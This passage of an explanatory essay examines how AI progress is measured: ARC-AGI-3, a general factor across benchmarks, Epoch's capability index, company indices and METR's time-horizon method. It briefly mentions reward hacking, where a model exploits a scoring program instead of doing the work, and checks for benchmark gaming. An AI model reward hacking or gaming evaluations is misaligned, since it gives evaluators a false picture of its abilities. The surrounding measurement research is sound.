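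His definition also limits which systems we can compare. They must be able to learn the same tasks and reach the same level of skill. They should also start with similar knowledge, because measuring the difference is impractical. A chess engine and a person fail the first condition, so we can't say which is more intelligent. A language model and a person may be able to learn many of the same tasks, but they don't start with similar knowledge, because the model was trained on much of the internet.

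The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tries to meet these conditions in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) with a set of unfamiliar games. Each game takes place on a grid of coloured cells, without words or instructions, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are also new to the game. People could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Many of those systems would have appeared to improve quickly on the graphs in the previous sections.

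Because the benchmark counts only actions, a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts the comparison as useful evidence but warns against treating human-like efficiency as the standard of good reasoning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cautions that such a benchmark may measure only skill at one type of puzzle. Training on similar puzzles can also undermine the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models had trained on many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the correct code numbers for the puzzle's colours although its instructions never mentioned them.

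Legg and Hutter disagree with definitions of intelligence that reward using fewer computing resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This objection doesn't apply to Chollet's main formula, which counts information rather than computing, but a similar one does. Someone who becomes a brilliant surgeon after twenty years of practice may seem no less intelligent than someone who becomes a competent one after five. Whether intelligence means what a system can do or how efficiently it learned to do it depends partly on how we choose to use the word. Chollet accepts this and does not present his definition as the only correct one.

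### The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

The writer Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, thinks no definition will produce a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he compares the usual picture of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution, with fish below mammals and people at the top. Nobody can rank an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a gorilla by intelligence, as such a ladder would require. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and a calculator excels at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, so "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept".

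A forum essay, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, makes the same objection. Its author asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401, although the model could write computer programs and speak dozens of languages. The author argues that no human has ever had such a mix of abilities, so people and AI cannot both be placed on a one-dimensional graph.

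The essay's examples are out of date. The author had also written that Gemini could not finish a Pokémon game, then added a correction because it had already finished one. One commenter reported that OpenAI's o3, released the day after the essay, wrote the 269 words correctly. But the argument requires only that AI abilities be uneven, not that any particular failure persist, and newer failures are easy to find. Another commenter replied that the unevenness may not matter for long, because a single line will describe the change well enough if AI goes from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within five years.

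The strongest reply grants that intelligence is not a single quantity. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this is also true of animal intelligence, yet people are plainly far ahead of chimpanzees, having been to the moon. It adds that an AI could be just as far ahead of people, whatever its particular weaknesses.

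This reply defeats Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, but only by giving up the strict partial order. As a commenter on the forum essay observed, a chimpanzee is probably better than a person at choosing a safe route through the treetops. If people do better than chimpanzees on 95 tasks out of 100, chimpanzees would rank first only with enormous weight on the other five. When nearly every reasonable set of weights produces the same ranking, we can rank the two without agreeing on the weights.

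A growth rate needs more than that agreement. We can agree that people are far ahead of chimpanzees without knowing whether people are twice or a thousand times as intelligent, or whether the gap is larger than the one between a chimpanzee and a squirrel. Different weights can produce the same order but very different answers to those questions.

### The common factor among language models

Research on intelligence testing allows a more precise reply to Kelly. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single underlying ability, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. A single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests. Several recent studies have looked for a similar factor in language models, treating models as the test-takers and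 benchmarks as the tests.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 models had results on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Krakauer put the five sets of scores on a common scale, then found the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. It captured 90% of the variation, compared with the roughly 20% expected from five unrelated benchmarks in a large sample.

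Part of the 90% arises because early language models do badly on every benchmark and later ones do well. Children between five and fifteen would show much the same pattern, because older children are better at almost everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight-line trend over time to each benchmark and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. The common factor still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation.

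Larger samples give similar figures.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024), as Krakauer reports | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |

In the study of 156 models, every benchmark had a loading (roughly, a correlation) above 0.76 on the factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that one factor explains almost 70% of the variation in another set of results, and that up to three factors are stronger than chance would produce.

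Researchers agree much less about the remaining factors. Krakauer's second factor explains 7% of the variation and separates reasoning (competition mathematics and science) from execution (arithmetic and programming). *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds one general factor, along with smaller links between benchmarks with similar content, such as mathematics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

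Krakauer argues that the general factor hides specialised abilities that trade off against each other. After he removes it, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. That average is weak evidence because removing a nearly equal-weighted sum of five scores leaves remainders that add up to about zero, so when some are high, others must be low. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that remain positively correlated may still be informative.

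He also suggests that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline.

The common factor counts against Kelly's claim that a mind cannot be good at everything because improving one ability means sacrificing another. Language models that are better at mathematics are usually better at programming too. However, there may still be trade-offs between abilities when resources are fixed. Larger houses tend to have both bigger kitchens and bigger bedrooms, but an architect with a fixed floor area may have to shrink one to enlarge the other.

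A common factor does not prove that a single ability causes language models' scores. Krakauer notes that the models learn from overlapping collections of text and that their developers aim at the same well-known benchmarks, either of which could make scores rise together. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores are better evidence of achievement than of intelligence. The cause hardly matters for ranking the models, because a single number summarises their scores on these benchmarks fairly well. Epoch AI's index relies on this when it combines benchmarks using item response theory.

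### From one family of systems to another

We cannot use a factor found among language models to rank Stockfish alongside them. Chollet explains why with the example of physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, marathon running, swimming and sit-ups, their results would probably all correlate, and we could call the common factor fitness. It would not follow that a very fit person could cope with any physical task, such as surviving on Venus. The tests include only things that people can do, and the factor summarises how people differ in doing them.

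Cars would also have a common factor, since a powerful engine helps with acceleration, top speed and towing. This factor and the one for human fitness would both be real, but we couldn't use either one to judge whether a car is fitter than a person.

Giving both families the same test does not solve the problem, because a score can indicate different things in each. Someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head has an exceptional memory and probably other unusual abilities, while a pocket calculator can only do arithmetic. Researchers once made this mistake with chess. Chollet quotes the computer scientist Allen Newell, who listed planning, reasoning, perception and several kinds of learning among the abilities that chess requires. People use these abilities to play, but Deep Blue won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, so its victory was not evidence that it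 had them.

Pooling the two families and looking for a general factor would not work either, because the result would depend on how many systems of each kind we included. For example, scores on a chess test and a reading test might be positively correlated among 100 language models. Adding 100 chess engines, which win every game and cannot read, would turn the correlation negative, because most of the variation would then be between the two families. Adding only one engine might leave it positive.

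### One set of scores, three patterns of growth

Sometimes the systems take the same tests, and each new system beats its predecessor on all of them. The partial order then ranks them without weighting the tests, but their growth rate still depends on how we combine the scores.

Suppose a laboratory releases one system a year for three years, and each system takes two tests. The systems score 10, 20 and 40 on the first test and 10, 11 and 12.1 on the second. Both tests have a true zero, so their growth rates are meaningful, and scores on each test grow exactly exponentially. We could combine each system's two scores into one by using the arithmetic mean (half the sum), the geometric mean (the square root of the product) or the harmonic mean (two divided by the sum of the reciprocals).

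| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 20 | 11 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 14.2 |
| Year 3 | 40 | 12.1 | 26.05 | 22 | 18.6 |
| Growth, year 1 to 2 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 48% | 42% |
| Growth, year 2 to 3 | 100% | 10% | 68% | 48% | 31% |

Progress is accelerating if measured by the arithmetic mean, because the first test makes up a growing share of the total and pulls the total's growth rate towards 100%. It is exponential if measured by the geometric mean, which grows 48% in both years. It is slowing down if measured by the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score.

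Each average can suit some purpose. Suppose the scores are tasks completed per hour. If a company has the system spend half its time on each kind of task, the arithmetic mean gives its average output per hour. If the company needs equal numbers of both, the slower kind takes up most of the time, and the harmonic mean gives the output. The geometric mean has no such simple interpretation here, but its growth rate doesn't depend on the units used for each test. If we reported the first test in units a tenth the size, making the scores 100, 200 and 400, the arithmetic mean would grow by 92% and then 95%, while the geometric mean would still grow by 48%.

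However, its growth rate depends on the weights. Giving the first test three-quarters of the weight raises the rate to 72% a year, and giving it one-quarter lowers the rate to 28%. Growth is exponential in both cases, but the doubling time is about 15 months with the first weighting and nearly three years with the second.

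## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Most benchmarks stay useful for a few years at best, and some for only months. Each one distinguishes only between models in a limited range of ability, because weaker models all score near 0% and stronger ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each case. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense.

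So neither test can measure the progress from GPT-2 to o3. Averaging each model's results doesn't help, because newer models usually take harder tests and so may have lower averages than older ones.

Schools face the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and psychologists developed item response theory to deal with it. The method uses right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. It can compare two pupils who had no questions in common if enough other pupils answered questions from both exams. It also identifies the most informative questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes work by Kipnis and colleagues, who used the method to shrink six AI benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 questions.

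Question-by-question results are unavailable for many benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, treat each benchmark as a single question with partial credit. Epoch AI uses this approach to produce the ECI.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method gives every model and every benchmark a position on the same scale. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ depends on the distance between them:

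$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. The link function $\sigma$, which turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score, is assumed to be the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1. Apart from the units and the slope, this is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, just as two equally rated chess players should each score half the points.

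Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current documentation of the index, illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). They are WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, the first of Chollet's puzzle benchmarks.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 145 | 49% | 48% |
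| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at telling apart models close to its own level, but it covers a much narrower range.

The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 27% on X, model B scores 73% on X and 27% on Y, and model C scores 73% on Y. On the logistic curve, a score of 27% puts a model about one unit below a benchmark's difficulty, and 73% puts it about one unit above. If we place X at 0, then A is at −1 and B is at 1. B is also one unit below Y, so Y is at 2 and C is at 3, four units above A. The formula also predicts that C would score about 95% on X and A about 5% on Y, although neither test has been run.

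Real scores never fit together this neatly, so a computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, 253 free values in all, until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index uses Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range as the model's score, with an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The calculation doesn't use release dates or data on computing power, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

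The benchmark scores don't fully determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch therefore had to choose two values, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no margin of error.

### What Epoch says the numbers mean

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that single scores mean nothing but equal gaps between scores should be equally "impressive", and it makes a similar claim about trends. A slope in points per year means nothing by itself, but a relative change in slope indicates that progress has become faster or slower. We can therefore compare the leading models' 14 points a year with the 6 points a year gained by the best models without reasoning training.

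Epoch AI adds that other measures we care about need not rise linearly with the index. When it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. As long as that relationship holds, linear growth in the index means exponential growth in the time horizon.

In the formula, 10-point gains are "equally impressive" in the sense that each multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the gain begins. The odds are the share of points the model wins divided by the share it loses. On ARC-AGI the factor is $e^{0.21\times 10}$, or about 8. A rise from 140 to 150 therefore takes the expected score from about 25% to 72%, while a rise from 100 to 110 takes it from 0.007% to 0.06%, a difference too small to detect on a test with a few hundred questions. Nobody can directly compare the two gains on ARC-AGI, or on any other benchmark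 with so narrow a range. The comparison relies on a chain of easier benchmarks and on the shape of the curve that joins them.

For people who find the numbers too abstract, Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between two familiar models as a unit. By this measure, o1-mini is half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. But they doubt how far intuition about such jumps can be trusted, and they don't know what a system two jumps beyond today's best could do.

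### The curve behind the gaps

The claim about equal gaps depends heavily on the link function. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on the same benchmark. In raw scores, the step from the first model to the second is 23 percentage points, and the step from the second to the third is 38. The logistic curve stretches distances near 0% and 100%, because gaining a point is harder there, and so makes the second step twice as large as the first.

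Statisticians also use asymmetrical S-shaped curves. If $x$ is the model's position relative to the benchmark, the complementary log-log curve is $1-e^{-e^{x}}$, which approaches 0% slowly and 100% quickly. The log-log curve is $e^{-e^{-x}}$, which does the reverse.

| Assumed curve | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
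| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Log-log | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |

The three models rank in the same order on all four curves. If they came out a year apart, progress sped up on every curve, but by 40% on one and 170% on another.

The right curve for a benchmark depends largely on which questions its writers chose. If a model answers every question up to its own level and none above it, its score is the share of questions at or below that level. When most questions are of middling difficulty and a few are extremely hard, the last points require enormous gains in capability, and something like the log-log curve fits. A benchmark with a long tail of easy questions would need something closer to the complementary log-log. Errors in the answer key can also keep a perfect model from reaching 100%. Epoch gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope, which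 shift and stretch the curve, but uses the same basic shape for all of them.

It is unclear from the scores which shape is best. Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well.

The choice of curve makes much less difference over longer periods. Suppose that the best model scores 27% on a benchmark at the start of each year, 50% in the middle and 88% at the end. A new benchmark with the same shape and slope then replaces the old one, and the best model scores 27% on it. If we call a full year's progress 100 points, the best model gains 33 points by the middle of the first year on the logistic curve, 41 on the complementary log-log and 27 on the log-log. It gains 100 points on all three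 by the end of the year, and 500 after five years. The curves therefore follow the same straight-line trend from year to year and differ only within each year.

The link function matters most when someone compares two neighbouring releases, such as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It could change the long-run trend only if the benchmarks changed over time.

### The price of real intervals

There is a way to give the intervals a firmer basis. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model in which every question has the same slope. A test-taker's odds of a right answer are then

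$$\frac{e^{C}}{e^{D}},$$

the same ratio of strengths as in the Bradley-Terry model for chess. If one test-taker has twice the odds of another on an easy question, they also have twice the odds on a hard one. It no longer matters which questions we use to compare them, and a gain of one unit has the same effect on the odds everywhere.

Epoch's index doesn't have this property. A gain of 5 points multiplies a model's odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI. To meet Rasch's condition, Epoch would have to keep only benchmarks with the same slope, and the index would lose much of the variety and range that make it useful. The resulting intervals would also describe only the odds of answering questions like those in the remaining benchmarks, so a model with ten times the odds on a set of programming problems wouldn't necessarily be ten times as good at programming.

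The Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken took the opposite approach in 1971. Mokken scaling drops the requirement of equal slopes and assumes no particular curve. It requires only that a more capable test-taker be at least as likely as a less capable one to answer each question correctly. Far more benchmarks would satisfy this condition, but the resulting scale is only ordinal, meaning that it ranks systems without measuring the distances between them.

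The index is a compromise between the two. Epoch keeps benchmarks with very different slopes, and it can still report gaps only because it assumes the same shape of curve for all of them.

The psychologist Joel Michell thinks this kind of assumption undermines much of psychological measurement. In *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997), he argues that psychologists assume mental abilities are quantities, as length is, without testing whether they are. People can be ranked by ability even if the differences between them have no definite sizes. Michell holds Stevens partly responsible, because if assigning numbers by any consistent rule counts as measurement, researchers have no reason to ask whether there is a quantity to measure.

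Michell later called psychometrics, the science of mental testing, a "pathological" science for this reason. In *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004), the psychometricians Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that item response models do test the assumption, although only together with other assumptions. The Rasch model, for example, predicts particular patterns of right and wrong answers. If those patterns don't appear, researchers have to reject the model, and its assumption of a quantity may be what is wrong.

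Michell responded by pointing out what he called the Rasch paradox. Suppose people made no mistakes on questions within their ability and no lucky guesses on questions beyond it. The results would then rank people and questions, but would give no information about the distances between them. The intervals on a Rasch scale come entirely from the mistakes and lucky guesses, so removing them leaves a weaker scale.

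Borsboom and Mellenbergh's defence is only partly convincing for AI benchmarks. The data can count against the assumption that one number describes each model. If that assumption held, the models would rank in the same order on every benchmark, apart from chance. But GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and trails it in software engineering, and Ho and colleagues find that Claude models beat predictions on a software benchmark, while Gemini models do so on one that uses images. Ho and colleagues accept that the single number is a simplification, and keep it because it predicts most scores well. However, a good fit is weak evidence for the sizes of the gaps between models when a different curve, with different gaps, fits equally well.

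### Benchmarks written to separate current models

The choice of questions for an AI benchmark depends partly on what existing models can do. A benchmark that every leading model passes, or that every model fails completely, is of little use for comparing them. Benchmark writers therefore look for problems that the best models sometimes solve, and Epoch prefers benchmarks that models have not yet saturated. As a result, the tests used to measure progress change as the models improve.

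Combining benchmarks can distort the scale if newer ones cover a narrower range of difficulty than older ones. A rise from 20% to 80% on a newer benchmark would then represent less progress than the same rise on an older one. The slope in Epoch's formula should correct for this, but it has to be estimated from models that took both kinds of test. Many of those models score close to 100% on the old benchmark and close to 0% on the new one, where the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve.

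Suppose two models score 90% and 95% on an old benchmark and 5% and 10% on a new one. On the logistic curve, the gap between the models' scores is the same on both benchmarks, so the benchmarks have equal slopes. The new benchmark's slope is 2.7 times as steep as the old one's on the complementary log-log curve, but only about 0.37 times as steep on the log-log curve. If later models climb from 10% to 90% on the new benchmark, their gain in capability, compared with the same climb on the old one, is equal on the logistic curve, about a third as large on the complementary log-log, and 2.7 times as large on the log-log. The same four scores are therefore compatible with progress that stays steady, slows sharply or speeds up sharply. Models with middling scores on both benchmarks would help to distinguish these cases, and Epoch's minimum of four scores between 10% and 90% makes such models more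 likely to be included.

A shift in the subjects that benchmarks test could also distort the trend. Suppose models gain one unit a year in language and three in mathematics, and half the benchmarks test each skill. A simple average rises by two units a year. If new benchmarks increase the share of mathematics to 80%, the average rises by 2.6 units a year, although models are improving no faster at either skill. Such a shift is plausible because developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics and programming, and new benchmarks are easier to build in these subjects, where answers are easy to check. Epoch's method is more complicated than a simple average, but a change in the mix of benchmarks can affect it in the same way.

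Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would give it about twice the influence on the index, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback of using overall scores instead of individual answers. They also think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

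They ran two checks on the choice of benchmarks. In the first, they repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The leading models' average gain was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year on the paper's original scale, close to the 0.55 units from the full set. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks. But a random selection has roughly the same mix of old and new tests as the full set, so this check would not detect a change that affected most of the new ones.

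In their second check, Ho and colleagues looked for signs that companies train their models to do well on particular tests. They compared benchmarks for which leading companies had published results with benchmarks for which those companies had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published group, which is less than three months' progress, and random groupings often produced differences that large. This is some evidence against widespread gaming. It doesn't address the distortion from newer benchmarks, because every benchmark in the comparison dated from 2024 or later.

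### The companies' own indices

AI companies have begun to use similar measures to monitor their own progress. Google DeepMind funded the research behind Epoch's index, and two of its researchers co-authored the paper. Google DeepMind also has its own internal measure, the General Capability Index. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses whether AI is speeding up AI research, and finds no significant acceleration overall.

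Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduces the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, an adaptation of Epoch's method that the company uses to look for accelerations in its models' capabilities. In April 2026 the index covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic counts some models more than once, treating different settings, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, as separate models.

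Anthropic combines the public and internal results into one table and estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. But only a few models and benchmarks connect the public results to the internal ones, so the company warns against comparing its scores with Epoch's. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeats the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The margin of error for Claude Mythos Preview was wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

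Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. It includes the tests its staff regularly track, and accepts that this is a form of selection. A different but equally reasonable set could give more or less weight to the new model's strengths, raising or lowering its score.

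## Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can do

If any current measure of AI can support a doubling time, it is METR's time horizon, because it is measured in minutes, which have a true zero, unlike points on Epoch AI's index. But a time horizon of zero need not mean zero capability. Stockfish would have a time horizon of zero because it can't read the instructions for any of METR's tasks, yet it plays chess better than any human.

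### How METR measures a time horizon

METR began in 2025 with 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA contains 66 small steps in software work. HCAST covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each. In January 2026 METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

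To find out how long the tasks take, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them as quickly as possible. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR lacks valid human times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's figure instead. The problem is worst for long tasks, and in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

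METR then runs each model about six times on every task. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring program instead of doing the work. The time the model takes doesn't count toward its horizon. METR says models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works for two hours.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

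$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\log h - \log t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task in human time, $h$ is the model's time horizon, $\alpha$ is the slope and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. This is Epoch's formula with $\log h$ in place of capability and $\log t$ in place of difficulty. Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures it by timing people on the tasks. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

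Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The long tasks take 16 times as long and the odds are one-sixteenth as high, so each doubling of task length halves the odds. With natural logarithms, $\alpha$ is 1.

| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
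| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

The model's 50% time horizon is one hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

Real results never lie exactly on such a curve, so a computer finds the values of $h$ and $\alpha$ that fit best. As a result, better results on short tasks can lower the time horizon. If we count all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes, its time horizon falls by about a quarter, because the curve has to become steeper to fit the improved results, and a steeper curve falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

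A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may still be much more likely to pass some of them than others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times and the longest measurable task

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the length of the tasks AI can do was doubling every seven months. An exponential trend fitted the leading models closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-shaped curve fits the data just as well. By November 2026, the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. Faisal names GPT-6 Astra among the models that can finish a week's work.

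The estimates became much less precise as models approached the limit of what the task suite could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that when METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and there were few of them. If a model solves most of the tasks in a suite, the curve of its success rate against task length crosses 50% where there is little or no data.

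In November, Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks, which raise the 16-hour limit that METR had put on reliable readings in May. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate. Going from one week to two might be a much bigger or smaller step for an AI than going from one hour to two.

### Whether the exponential comes from AI or from people

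Critics of the time horizon can accept all of METR's data and still question what the exponential describes. In a suite of 16 tasks, for example, the shortest might take a person 4 seconds and each of the others twice as long as the one before, so that the longest takes about 36 hours. A model that can do the first eight tasks has a horizon of roughly 9 minutes, and one that can do the first nine has a horizon of about 17 minutes. Each extra task adds about 6 percentage points to the share of tasks solved and doubles the horizon. If the best model can do one more task every four months, the share of tasks solved rises linearly while the horizon grows exponentially.

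METR's results follow nearly the same pattern, with about one doubling for every 6 percentage points. Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory to estimate each model's ability, without converting the scores to minutes. With a suitable zero and unit, these scores match the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). The logarithm of the time horizon therefore carries much the same information as an ordinary test score.

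The critics also argue that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. A programmer might correct a misspelt name in one minute and spend a 40-hour week finding a rare memory fault. Finding the fault takes 2,400 times as long, but few people would call it 2,400 times as difficult, or say that a programmer who can do it is 2,400 times as capable as one who can only correct the name.

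If both claims are true, the shape of METR's graph may depend on the people who timed the tasks. Suppose AI masters one more level of difficulty every four months, and three people have timed a task at each level.

| Month | Level mastered | Anna's time | Ben's time | Carla's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 | 2 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 3 | 4 hours | 18 hours | 3 hours |
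| 12 | 4 | 8 hours | 54 hours | 4 hours |

The same AI's time horizon doubles every four months if Anna times the tasks, doubles about every two and a half months if Ben does, and grows linearly if Carla does.

Some of the evidence that real people resemble Anna or Ben is weaker than it looks. Psychologists often find that some people take several times as long as others on the same test question. METR's engineers, for instance, were about ten times faster than its contractors at tasks from METR's code. But differences between people on the same task don't show how one person's time changes as tasks get harder. The usual statistical model of response times makes time exponential in difficulty, but only because it defines a question's difficulty as the logarithm of the time it takes.

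Nguyen and Fithian's comparison is more useful because they estimate difficulty from the AI models' successes and failures. Over most of the range, each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds about the same difficulty for AI, as the critics' argument predicts. But between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So even the logarithm of the horizon is only roughly an interval scale.

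A defender can reply that the levels of difficulty are no more real than the minutes. Their spacing comes from the logistic curve, and we could space them differently. METR's formula can also be written as

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\alpha},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model from chess, with a model of strength $h^\alpha$ playing against a task of strength $t^\alpha$. As with strengths and Elo ratings, the horizon and its logarithm describe the same progress, and the critics haven't shown that the logarithm is the true scale.

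### Time as the price of labour

The best reason to prefer minutes is that employers pay for labour by the hour. Minutes might be a good unit for usefulness even if they are a poor one for intelligence. A model that can do tasks twice as long would then be twice as useful.

However, the time horizon measures the length of single tasks, not the total amount of work a model can do. METR explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share the work. A model with a one-hour horizon could still replace a thousand hours of paid labour.

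How much more work a model can do when its horizon lengthens depends on how paid hours are divided between short and long tasks. For simplicity, suppose that a model can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. Two companies each have tasks that take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. The first spends 100 hours a month on tasks of each length. The second spends 100 hours a month on 1-hour tasks, 100 on 2-hour tasks, 200 on 4-hour tasks, 400 on 8-hour tasks and 800 on 16-hour tasks.

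| Time horizon | Hours covered at the first company | Hours covered at the second company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | 100 |
| 2 hours | 200 | 200 |
| 4 hours | 300 | 400 |
| 8 hours | 400 | 800 |
| 16 hours | 500 | 1,600 |

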